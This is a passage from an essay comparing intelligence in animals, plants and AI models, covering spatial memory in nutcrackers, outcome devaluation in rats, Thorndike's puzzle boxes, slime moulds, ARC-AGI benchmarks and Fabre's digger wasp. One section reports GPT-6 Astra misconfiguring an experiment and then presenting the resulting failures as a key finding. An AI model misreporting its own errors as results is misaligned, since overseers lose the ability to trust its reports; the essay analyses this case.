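Balda and Kamil report in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* that in a year with many pine cones, one nutcracker can bury between 22,000 and 33,000 seeds in over 7,000 places. It spends less than 30 seconds on each place and finds many of them months later, sometimes through snow. In the laboratory, nutcrackers have remembered for up to 285 days where they hid seeds.

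A bird could do this with a memory that is very good in general or only for places. Olson (1995), in *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*, compared nutcrackers with pinyon jays, scrub jays and Mexican jays, which depend on stored seeds to different degrees. As Balda and Kamil describe the procedure, a bird pecked a red or green spot on a screen, went to the back of the box to peck a yellow light, and then chose between a red and a green spot. It got food for choosing the colour it had not pecked at the start. Once a bird had learned the task, the delay before the choice grew by 0.1 seconds after each correct answer and shrank by 0.2 seconds after each mistake. The delay therefore settles at about the length where the bird is right two times out of three, so a longer delay indicates a better memory.

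The four species did not differ significantly in their memory for colours, and the nutcrackers were among the weaker performers. The same birds then did an almost identical task in which they had to remember a spot's position, and the nutcrackers were far better than all three jays.

The colour task works as a control. If nutcrackers were simply calmer in captivity, hungrier, or better at pecking screens, they should have done better on both tasks. The species did not differ significantly on colours, which makes a large general advantage for nutcrackers unlikely, though it doesn't establish that the species are equal.

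"Memory for places" may still be too broad a description of what nutcrackers are good at. In an experiment that Balda and Kamil report, nutcrackers and pinyon jays did best at remembering which holes in a room they had already emptied. But in a radial maze, pinyon jays and scrub jays did better than nutcrackers (Gould-Beierle, 2000, *A comparison of four corvid species*). Tasks that psychologists call spatial can evidently make different demands.

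Unlike AlphaGo, the nutcracker is not a narrow system. Tornick (2012), in *An investigation of non-spatial cognitive abilities in an asocial corvid*, tested nutcrackers in three areas that did not involve spatial memory and found that they performed much like social mammals and other birds of the crow family. The nutcracker seems to have a fairly ordinary range of abilities for its family, except that its spatial memory is far stronger than the rest.

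### The uneven abilities of AI models

A single score hides this kind of unevenness. The invented specialist and generalist behave very differently, yet they scored 0.25 and 0.244. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind that Legg co-wrote, reports a profile instead. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight at once.

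To build a profile, testers would give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that the answers could not be in its training data. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, the profile would record the percentage of those people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and say that good tests are still lacking for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

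They suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world situations. This is a higher standard than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the actual proportion must be higher, but it is still less than half.

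The framework takes its faculties from research on humans, so its choice of domains is based on one species. That is reasonable for its purpose of comparing AI with people. It would work less well for the nutcracker, because an average score for memory would hide the bird's best ability. Burnell and colleagues accept that AI systems may have abilities that humans lack, and that some human faculties may not matter for machines.

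Until someone completes such profiles, the evidence about current models comes from separate tests, which give very different impressions. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described tests of the same model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design, coding and planning research. The models met on average 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced.

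The two percentages measure different things, so their difference does not measure unevenness. The kinds of failure are more informative, since the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

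Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results are weaker evidence against generality than they might seem, because most adults would also fail to meet the standard of an Epoch researcher. A model could fail every task here and still outperform most of the people in DeepMind's proposed sample. The results do count against assuming that a model with a high score in mathematics will do equally good work elsewhere. Mollick (2026) comes to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using the newer Claude model, which he finds broad and often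 expert but well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall on Epoch's index but trails it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Giving software engineering enough weight would reverse the overall order, just as changing the reference machine can.

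Some test designers choose the weights openly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that select domains by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. They leave out government and real estate because they want to track the work where the best models will matter most. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but an average over those fields is not a neutral estimate of how general a model is.

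### Finding out what an animal wants

Epoch judged the models by its own goals. Legg and Hutter also supply the goal, since every agent in their framework must collect reward. They considered building a particular goal into each agent, but that would have limited the agent to that goal. Explaining the goal in words would have required an agent that understands language. A reward signal avoids both problems, and animal trainers use food in much the same way.

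The disadvantage is that an agent can score badly because it isn't interested in the task. A cat that prefers sleep to treats may get the same score as a cat that wants the treats but cannot work out how to earn them. Coelho Mollo's symptom concerns goals that the system itself plausibly has. Observers therefore have to discover those goals, and behaviour is usually their main evidence.

Inferring a goal only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain is circular, as with the robot that supposedly wanted to test the wall. Researchers can avoid this by changing how much an animal values an outcome, without intervening on the action itself, and then observing whether the action changes.

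In experiments published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then took the lever away and gave the rats one of the foods followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill and turned them against that food. For some rats this was the earned food, and for others the free food. When the lever came back, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less than the others.

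This design, called outcome devaluation, rules out several other explanations. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general cannot account for the difference. No pellets arrived in the final stage, so the rats could not learn by pressing the lever that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this pellet, and that this pellet was now bad. If reward had merely strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, both groups should have pressed equally.

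In 1996, Dickinson and other colleagues addressed the objection that the rats avoided the lever because it reminded them of the nasty pellet. They used a single pole that rats could push left for one food and right for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. If the rats had simply been avoiding the pole, they would have pushed less in both directions.

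Practice can remove the effect of devaluing a reward. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group, but in the second, rats with devalued food pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Their pressing had become a habit that the sight of the lever could trigger regardless of the food's value.

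A lever press by a rat with little training looks much like one by a rat with a lot. The difference appears only when the value of the food changes, and the same rat can press for the sake of the food one week and out of habit a few weeks later. Changing the food's value is a stricter test of goal-directedness than Coelho Mollo's description. A habitual press suits a hungry rat's goals as long as the pellets are good, so it would normally count as appropriate on his account.

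### The intentional stance and the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a more general way of attributing goals, as one of three stances for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker or natural selection shaped it to, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. People who play chess against a computer take this stance when they expect it to protect its queen.

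According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs and goals, and needs no further inner ingredient. One objection is that this would include almost everything, since one could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to. Dennett replies that this description adds nothing, because everyone could already predict that the lectern would not move.

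Anyone who knows that a strip of metal in a thermostat bends as it cools and closes a switch can predict everything the thermostat will do. One can also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and turns on the heating because it believes the room is too cold, but the prediction doesn't require this. The switch would work just as well on a fish tank, so nothing in it relates specifically to rooms. Dennett thought that as engineers gave such a device more ways to sense its surroundings and more ways to act, descriptions of its beliefs and wants would become more specific and more useful, though he saw no exact point at which they would become true.

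When someone turns the thermostat's dial down to 17 degrees, the heating stops because the dial moves the switching point directly. This looks like passing a crude version of the devaluation test, but nothing in the thermostat connects a changed outcome with an action that used to produce it. A better test is to disconnect the boiler. The thermostat will keep signalling for heat indefinitely, whereas a cold person would give up on the boiler and light a fire.

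The intentional stance can become circular in the same way, because an observer can explain away any failed prediction by attributing a different goal. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem because their design required them to specify in advance what a rat that wanted the pellet would do. An attributed goal is more credible the more often it predicts behaviour in situations that were not used to infer it.

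### Goals that come from a prompt

A person can give an LLM agent a goal in one sentence, such as "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon." In 2007, Legg and Hutter decided against giving agents goals in language because they could not assume that an agent would understand it. The intentional stance now works quite well for the LLM agent. One can predict, without knowing anything about its internal numbers, that it will compare several airlines and try another website if the first is down.

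An experimenter could adapt the devaluation test to an agent booking a traveller's flight to a conference in Lisbon. While looking for the traveller's passport number, the agent would come across an email saying that the conference has been cancelled. Telling the agent directly that the trip is off would prove little, because it might simply treat the message as an instruction to stop. If the agent reads the email and books the flight anyway, it is behaving like the rats after 500 presses. If it stops to ask whether the traveller still wants to go, it has probably combined the two facts, as the less practised rats did. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent doesn't stop to ask after every email.

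Whether a goal belongs to the agent or to the user is partly a question of where the goal came from. A fox's hunger comes from natural selection, yet we still say the fox has goals, so a goal that comes from a prompt could also be a real goal of the agent. But it may last only as long as the prompt does. To find more lasting goals of the model, researchers would have to look for behaviour that stays the same across many different prompts, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies "propensities" and treat them separately from abilities. Even a very stable propensity might be closer to a habit than to a goal, so researchers have reason to vary the consequences of the behaviour as well as the prompts.

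Uncertainty about goals also makes failures harder to interpret. When GPT-6 Astra presented its own faulty set-up as a discovery, it may have been trying to learn about the other models and made a mistake. Or its training may have favoured reports that look like findings, in which case it succeeded at something Epoch had not asked for. The error fits both explanations, but Epoch could begin to separate them by repeating the task with the same fault and making clear that a report of "no usable result" would be fully acceptable.

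## Learning from experience

George Romanes made learning the criterion of mind in *Animal Intelligence* (1882), long before Fridland made it the criterion of intelligence. He proposed asking whether an organism learns to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones, from its own experience. He argued that an inherited reflex can suit an animal's usual surroundings very well, but that heredity cannot have prepared a particular animal for changes within its own lifetime. If the animal adjusts to those changes, Romanes thought, more than reflex must be at work.

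Romanes's argument that learning is evidence of a mind overlooks the possibility that natural selection gave the animal a general mechanism for repeating whatever worked before. Such a mechanism would produce suitable responses to events that none of its ancestors met. Romanes did accept that his criterion could mislead in both directions. An animal that does not learn may still have a mind, so a failure to learn does little to prove that it lacks one.

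Romanes took much of his evidence from other people's stories about animals. He sifted them by rules, such as looking for independent observers who reported the same thing. He then interpreted them by analogy with the human mind, asking what he would have thought or felt if he had acted as the animal did. His coachman's cat, for example, could open a door by hanging from the handle with one front paw, pressing the thumb latch with the other, and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. Romanes concluded that she understood how doors work. He supposed that she had watched people open the door and had reasoned that a paw could do what a hand does.

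### Yerkes's doubts about a single sign

Other scientists used learning as a pass-or-fail test of whether an animal has a mind. The physiologist Jacques Loeb held that an animal that can learn has associative memory, and that associative memory is the criterion of consciousness. Albrecht Bethe applied the same standard to a crab and concluded that it had no mental processes, because it had not learned to avoid a dangerous object after five or more bad experiences.

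The American psychologist Robert Yerkes, in *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic* (1905), asked who should decide how many chances an animal gets to learn. By his rough figures, a crayfish needs a hundred or more experiences to learn what a frog learns in twenty and a dog in five. If crabs are at all like crayfish, a crab that can learn is almost as likely to fail five times as one that can't. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so Bethe's result is hardly evidence about whether crabs can learn.

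Yerkes also thought the test was too easy to pass. He believed that experience can modify all living matter, and he knew of no organism shown to be incapable of learning. Herbert Jennings had found that even *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, reacts differently to a stimulus it has recently met, although the change soon fades. If everything alive can learn, learning alone cannot show which organisms have minds.

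Yerkes therefore recommended using all the available signs together, and listed six roughly in order of increasing importance. Three concern the body: its general form, its nervous system, and how specialised the parts of the nervous system are. The other three concern behaviour: telling stimuli apart, changing a reaction through experience, and varying reactions spontaneously to meet a new situation. He tried the list on a sea anemone. Its body and nerves are too unlike ours to support much of a conclusion. It does react differently to different stimuli, but nobody had properly studied whether it learns, and its reactions looked uniform. Yerkes gave it the lowest of three grades of consciousness.

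He was looking for consciousness rather than intelligence, but his reasons for doubting any single sign apply equally to adaptivity. He also anticipated the case for species-neutrality when he warned that too much emphasis on anatomy would lead people to deny that ants and bees have minds. His most useful suggestion was to ask how an animal learns, since association and reasoning may both lead to the same successful act.

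### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Edward Thorndike had already published a study of this kind in 1898. The study, which he later reprinted in a book with the same title as Romanes's, *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), begins by attacking anecdotes. He complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times without anyone writing to a scientific magazine, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers immediately becomes a story. If, for example, one cat in a thousand opened a latched door by accident, then 50 out of 50,000 cats that pawed at doors would succeed. Someone who heard only about those 50 would think cats understand latches.

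Thorndike also objected that the collectors of anecdotes usually studied a single case and did not know the animal's history. Nobody had recorded how the coachman's cat behaved the first time she jumped at the handle. To observe an animal's learning from the beginning, Thorndike shut hungry cats, mostly kittens, in boxes about 50 centimetres long and 30 high, and left food in sight outside. A cat could get out by a simple act, such as pulling a loop, pressing a lever or turning a wooden button. One box had a thumb latch much like the one on the coachman's door. Thorndike timed each escape and kept putting the cat back until its times were short and steady. If a cat had not escaped after a certain time, he took it out without feeding it.

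In the simplest box, the cat had to claw or bite a wire loop that hung near the front. At first, a cat typically squeezed at the gaps, clawed at the bars and bit whatever it could reach until it happened to move the loop. One cat took 160 seconds the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15. By the end of its 24 trials, it took about 7 seconds.

Thorndike took the gradual slope of these curves as evidence against reasoning. A cat that worked out what the loop did should have used it at once on every later trial, so its escape times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. In his view, the curves showed "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain". This fits Morgan's Canon, the rule not to explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Thorndike accepted that a simple and obvious act might produce a sudden drop without reasoning, since a single success could form the association.

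Critics replied that the animals had no chance to reason in Thorndike's boxes. In 1899, Wesley Mills compared the experiment to burying a man alive in a coffin to study normal human psychology. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later stressed that an animal can hardly show understanding of a mechanism it cannot see. Thorndike's own descriptions support this objection for some of the boxes. In one, the loop hung at the back, and a string outside the box, "inaccessible and invisible from within", connected it to the bolt. Once the bolt was up, a weight pulled the door open. The cat could see nothing that linked the loop to the door, so a person in the same position would also have had to use trial and error.

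Cats instinctively attack the largest openings, so Thorndike put the loops and levers away from those openings to keep instinct from helping. But moving the mechanism away from the door also removed some of the information that a reasoning cat could have used.

The objection is weaker for the box with the wooden button, because the button itself held the door shut and the cat could reach it. Thorndike also released some cats whenever they licked themselves. They learned to do this, and over time the lick shrank to a token movement. No reasoning about doors could have led them to lick, so association must be enough for at least some of this learning. A researcher could test whether seeing a mechanism helps cats by giving similar groups of cats the same latch with its parts either visible or covered. If both groups improved equally slowly, Thorndike's conclusion would be much better supported.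 His curves are good evidence of how his cats escaped from his boxes, but weaker evidence of what cats can work out elsewhere.

### Harlow's learning sets

Thorndike measured improvement on one problem at a time, but in the 1940s Harry Harlow measured improvement from one problem to the next. Delius and Delius, in *Intelligences and Brains*, describe his method with macaques. A monkey first had to learn that there was a peanut under a toy car and none under a toy aeroplane. Once it chose the car consistently, it got a new pair, such as a cup and a can, and then many more. The monkeys needed many trials to learn the early pairs, but by about the hundredth pair they chose correctly from the second trial onwards.

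A monkey's first choice between two new objects is a guess, but the result reveals where the food is. The best possible strategy is then to stay with the same object if it hid a peanut and switch if it did not. Harlow called the acquired readiness to do this a learning set, because the monkey had learned something about a whole type of problem.

The result complicates Thorndike's argument. The same monkey learns its first problem gradually, but long practice enables it to learn its hundredth suddenly. An observer who saw only one of these problems might credit the monkey with insight or deny that it had any, depending on which one it was. The shape of a learning curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the animal has done before.

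Learning sets also seemed to offer a way to rank species, but an animal's results can depend on how it is tested. Chimpanzees became nearly perfect on the second trial after about a dozen pairs, and most children aged six or seven need only two or three. Rats improved very little when trained to jump towards one of two doors with different patterns, falling into a net if they chose the wrong one. Rats are active at night and poorly equipped to recognise patterns in daylight. When Slotnick and Katz used smells and a more suitable procedure in 1974, rats were far more capable.

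How two species compare on a learning task can depend on which sense the task uses. In one task, an animal learns which object is correct in each of two pairs, and the experimenter then repeatedly reverses both pairs together. An animal that discovers the reversal in one pair can apply it to the other without further trials. Pigeons did this with pictures, though not perfectly. Two bottlenose dolphins never did it with pictures, but they easily learned the corresponding relations with sounds and then did better than the pigeons.

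Even fair stimuli don't guarantee a sensible ranking. Siemann and colleagues gave 20 university students a version of the reversal task with irregular polygons. Many followed the rule after five reversals, but a few never improved significantly. Most macaques learn a simpler version within a few reversals, but nobody would conclude that they are more intelligent than those students. According to Delius and Delius, researchers have largely given up trying to design a universal intelligence test for animals. Improvement across problems is still good evidence that an individual has learned something general, but it is much less useful for comparing species whose senses differ.

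### Plants and slime moulds

Yerkes's worry that everything alive might pass the test has become more pressing as biologists have looked for learning in organisms without nerves. The leaves of *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, fold when disturbed. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported repeatedly dropping potted mimosas about 15 centimetres onto a soft surface. The leaves folded at first, but after many harmless drops they stayed open, and they also stayed open when the researchers repeated the drops a month later.

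Habituation is a declining response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. Tiredness can produce the same decline, so researchers check whether a different stimulus still gets a response. Gagliano's group shook plants that had stopped folding their leaves when dropped, and the leaves folded. Robert Biegler argued in 2018 that the evidence for habituation was insufficient. A shake may be a stronger stimulus than a short drop, and so could make even tired leaves fold. The plants' reduced response to drops a month later is harder to explain by tiredness, though a lasting physical effect of the drops might account for it.

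The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. In a maze with food at two points, it ends up connecting the food by a short route. This looks like planning, but Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, explain it through the flow of fluid in the tubes. They give the energy cost of the flow as

½ Σ (L / D) × Q²

where the sum covers every tube, L is the tube's length, D is how easily fluid passes through it, and Q is the amount of flow.

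Suppose a slime mould has two equally wide tubes joining the same pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. Moving the fluid takes the least energy when two thirds of it goes through the short tube. Tubes that carry more fluid grow and those that carry less shrink, so the short tube soon carries an even larger share, until the long one disappears. No part of the slime mould compares the two routes. Solé and colleagues say the solution comes from the organism's growth and the experimenter's maze together.

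A slime mould that finds a short route once has also not shown learning in Romanes's sense, since it might do no better in a second maze. Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour found better evidence in 2016. To reach food, their slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, bitter substances that they normally avoid. The moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed about as fast as moulds on a plain bridge. Those used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa. If the moulds had merely been worn out or damaged, they should have treated both substances alike.

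Gagliano and other colleagues made a stronger claim about pea plants in 2016. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped tubes and, over three days, blew air from a fan down one arm shortly before shining light from the same arm or the opposite one. When the seedlings reached the fork, the researchers used the fan alone. Most seedlings grew towards the arm where the fan's position predicted light, whereas the fan had no effect on untrained plants. This would be classical conditioning, with the fan as the signal for light.

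Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and analysed the results without knowing which treatment each plant had received. Markel found no evidence that the peas had learned the association. Gagliano's group replied that the growing conditions had differed in ways that could matter. That is possible, but until other laboratories reproduce the original result, it seems more reasonable to think that peas have not shown associative learning.

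Mimosas and slime moulds may still meet Romanes's criterion as he worded it, because habituation modifies an old adjustment through individual experience. Someone who holds the liberal view can accept this. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026), for instance, includes single cells and even networks of genes among flexible problem-solvers. On the conservative view, habituation to one substance is a slight sign of adaptivity, and the organism would also have to show generality and flexibility to count as intelligent. Yerkes would have asked what kind of learning it was. Habituation is among the simplest kinds, since the organism only has to respond less to a familiar stimulus.

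### Learning with fixed weights

An LLM can adjust to what happens during a session even when its internal numbers, called weights, are fixed. If a user invents a language in which the names of broken things end in "-ka" and gives three examples, the model may correctly form the word for a broken chair. It can do this because it computes each new word from input that includes the earlier text.

Learning of this kind fits Coelho Mollo's description of adaptivity, because the model's behaviour changes appropriately in response to its past interactions with the user. Training is harder to classify. It shapes the model before anyone uses it, as heredity shapes an animal before birth, but it also works through a long series of experiences, as an upbringing does.

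Romanes thought that learning revealed a mind because nothing could have prepared the animal to change its behaviour in that way. But training can prepare an LLM for a great deal, so a model that seems to pick up a rule during a session may only be reproducing it from its training data. A tester therefore needs tasks unlike anything in that data, and some account of how much help the model had before it started.

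### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed such an account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a given level of skill on one task, a simplified version of his formula is

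efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the solution differs more from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant information the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full measure averages over many tasks.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6 / (20 + 10), or 0.02. The other needs 280 units, so its efficiency is 0.6 / (20 + 280), or 0.002. A test of skill alone would give them equal scores, but the first scores ten times higher on Chollet's measure. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the lengths of shortest programs,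 as Legg and Hutter did with K.

Chollet also designed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely on basic ideas, such as objects and counting, that nearly all people have. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that LLMs had gone from 0 per cent in 2020 to only 5 per cent in 2024, before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 per cent that December. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

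A correct grid does not show which rule the model used. Researchers have studied this problem with ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver also receives all the examples at once, so it never has to decide what to find out.

The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), consists of small games without instructions. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The player has to find out by acting what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A player scores 100 per cent by completing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

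The best model scored 0.51 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, when it appeared in March 2026. In July, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent and, about two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions Astra took with the number taken by about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median among only the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

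### How much a model may remember

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model keeps from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results for two other models in both conditions.

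| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2 per cent, so the choice of harness also affects which model comes first.

The weights are the same in both columns, so these differences cannot come from better training. They roughly indicate how much the models depend on what they retain during a game. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC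 Prize responded that a standard set-up without special settings makes comparisons between companies fair.

Both set-ups are reasonable, but the adapter is closer to the conditions in which people play, because a person remembers why they made the last move without having to write it down. Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has the model write a program describing the game. The model tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan its moves. Using Claude models, they reached 99 per cent on the public games without changing any weights. Some of the credit for this result belongs to the people who designed the procedure, because they added to what Chollet calls the priors.

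Even Astra's result covers only part of Chollet's formula. Counting actions measures experience within the game, but not the knowledge a model brings from training, which may include a vast amount about games, code and puzzles. Human players also bring years of experience and innate abilities from evolution, and nobody has measured either total. The result is strong evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules from a few actions, but it doesn't establish that Astra would need less experience than a person in total.

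ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can learn any skill as efficiently as people can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn. When a session ends, a model with fixed weights also loses what it worked out, unless someone saves its notes. Jennings had a similar reservation about *Stentor*. He thought its behaviour came close to intelligence, but that a successful reaction would have to last a long time to really change the organism's life.

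## Flexible and rigid behaviour

Learning appears over repeated attempts, but circumstances can also change during a single attempt. A fox on its usual route, for example, may find a gate shut that was open the night before. Researchers test for flexibility by creating such changes deliberately. They let a routine begin, change something its success depends on, and watch whether the behaviour still serves its goal. If the animal or machine carries on as though nothing had happened, they conclude that the routine is rigid, even if it looked clever before the change.

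Halina finds that this method underlies many judgements that an animal only seems intelligent, though she rejects dividing animals into rigid and intelligent ones. The method is reasonable if the disturbance is fair.

### Fair and unfair disturbances

A fair test of flexibility has to change something that matters to the goal. Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a door to a shelf. If someone paints the shelf green, the robot should carry on as before, so its lack of reaction is no evidence of rigidity.

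If someone moves a shelf after a robot last looks at it, the robot will put its parcel down where the shelf used to be, because its camera missed the change. To adjust, a system has to perceive the change, or at least its effects, while it can still respond.

Moving the shelf in plain view may be too easy a test. If engineers trained the robot with the shelf in fifty different positions, it has already practised responding to a move to any of them. A ladder lying across the aisle would be a better test, as long as nothing like it occurred in training. Natural selection can prepare animals in the way that training prepares the robot. Many moths dive when they hear a hunting bat, which is an excellent response to a sudden change, but they inherit it.

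An unfair test can make a flexible system look rigid or a rigid one look flexible. Failure is weak evidence of rigidity if the change was invisible or irrelevant to the system, because even a flexible system would probably not respond. An inflexible system will probably succeed if training or evolution has already supplied the answer, so success in that case is weak evidence of flexibility. No test can completely exclude what a system has learned or inherited, because every response draws on it. The tester only has to rule out a ready-made response to the particular change being tested.

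### Fabre's wasp

The best-known disturbance test used a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and carries it to her burrow as food for her larva. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and drags it inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was below. She came out, brought it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

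In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote from Fabre into cognitive science. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer's memory. Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version in 1973 and kept returning to the story for thirty years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought it to a much larger audience in his 1982 *Scientific American* column. He coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

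In the passages Halina quotes, Hofstadter ranks the wasp one level above "a stuck record", and Dennett writes that the biologist's small intervention reveals "her essentially mindless mechanicity". Dennett also considered whether humans might be sphexish in less obvious ways. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that if insects' behaviour were never more flexible than the wasp's, we would have no reason to believe they have minds.

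Their reasoning is somewhat persuasive. The visit looks like an inspection, but a wasp that has just inspected her burrow has no obvious reason to do it again. If she does it forty times, perhaps a cricket at the entrance triggers the visit, whatever happened before.

But Fabre also reported a different result, which most retellings leave out. Every wasp he tested in the first colony persisted. In a second colony, some distance away, the wasp repeated her routine two or three times, then took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, though some took longer than others. The next day, at another site, he found persistent wasps again. Fabre decided that the adaptable wasps were exceptions. He gave no reason, but Keijzer points out that the conclusion suited Fabre's view of instinct.

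The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, who accepted Darwin's theory and saw variation everywhere in wasps, repeated the test and watched a wasp change her routine. Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular science book that reports their result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but he left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder for readers to check.

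Keijzer collects the later tests as well, and the results vary widely.

| Researchers | Species | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | Forty repeats with one wasp; in another colony, wasps broke out after a few |
| Peckham and Peckham, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | One wasp broke out after about four, four and seven repeats on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before breaking out |
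| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times and 10 broke out |

Jane Brockmann's study is the most systematic of these. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen positions around the entrance, 2 to 8 centimetres away, in random order. Five wasps gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

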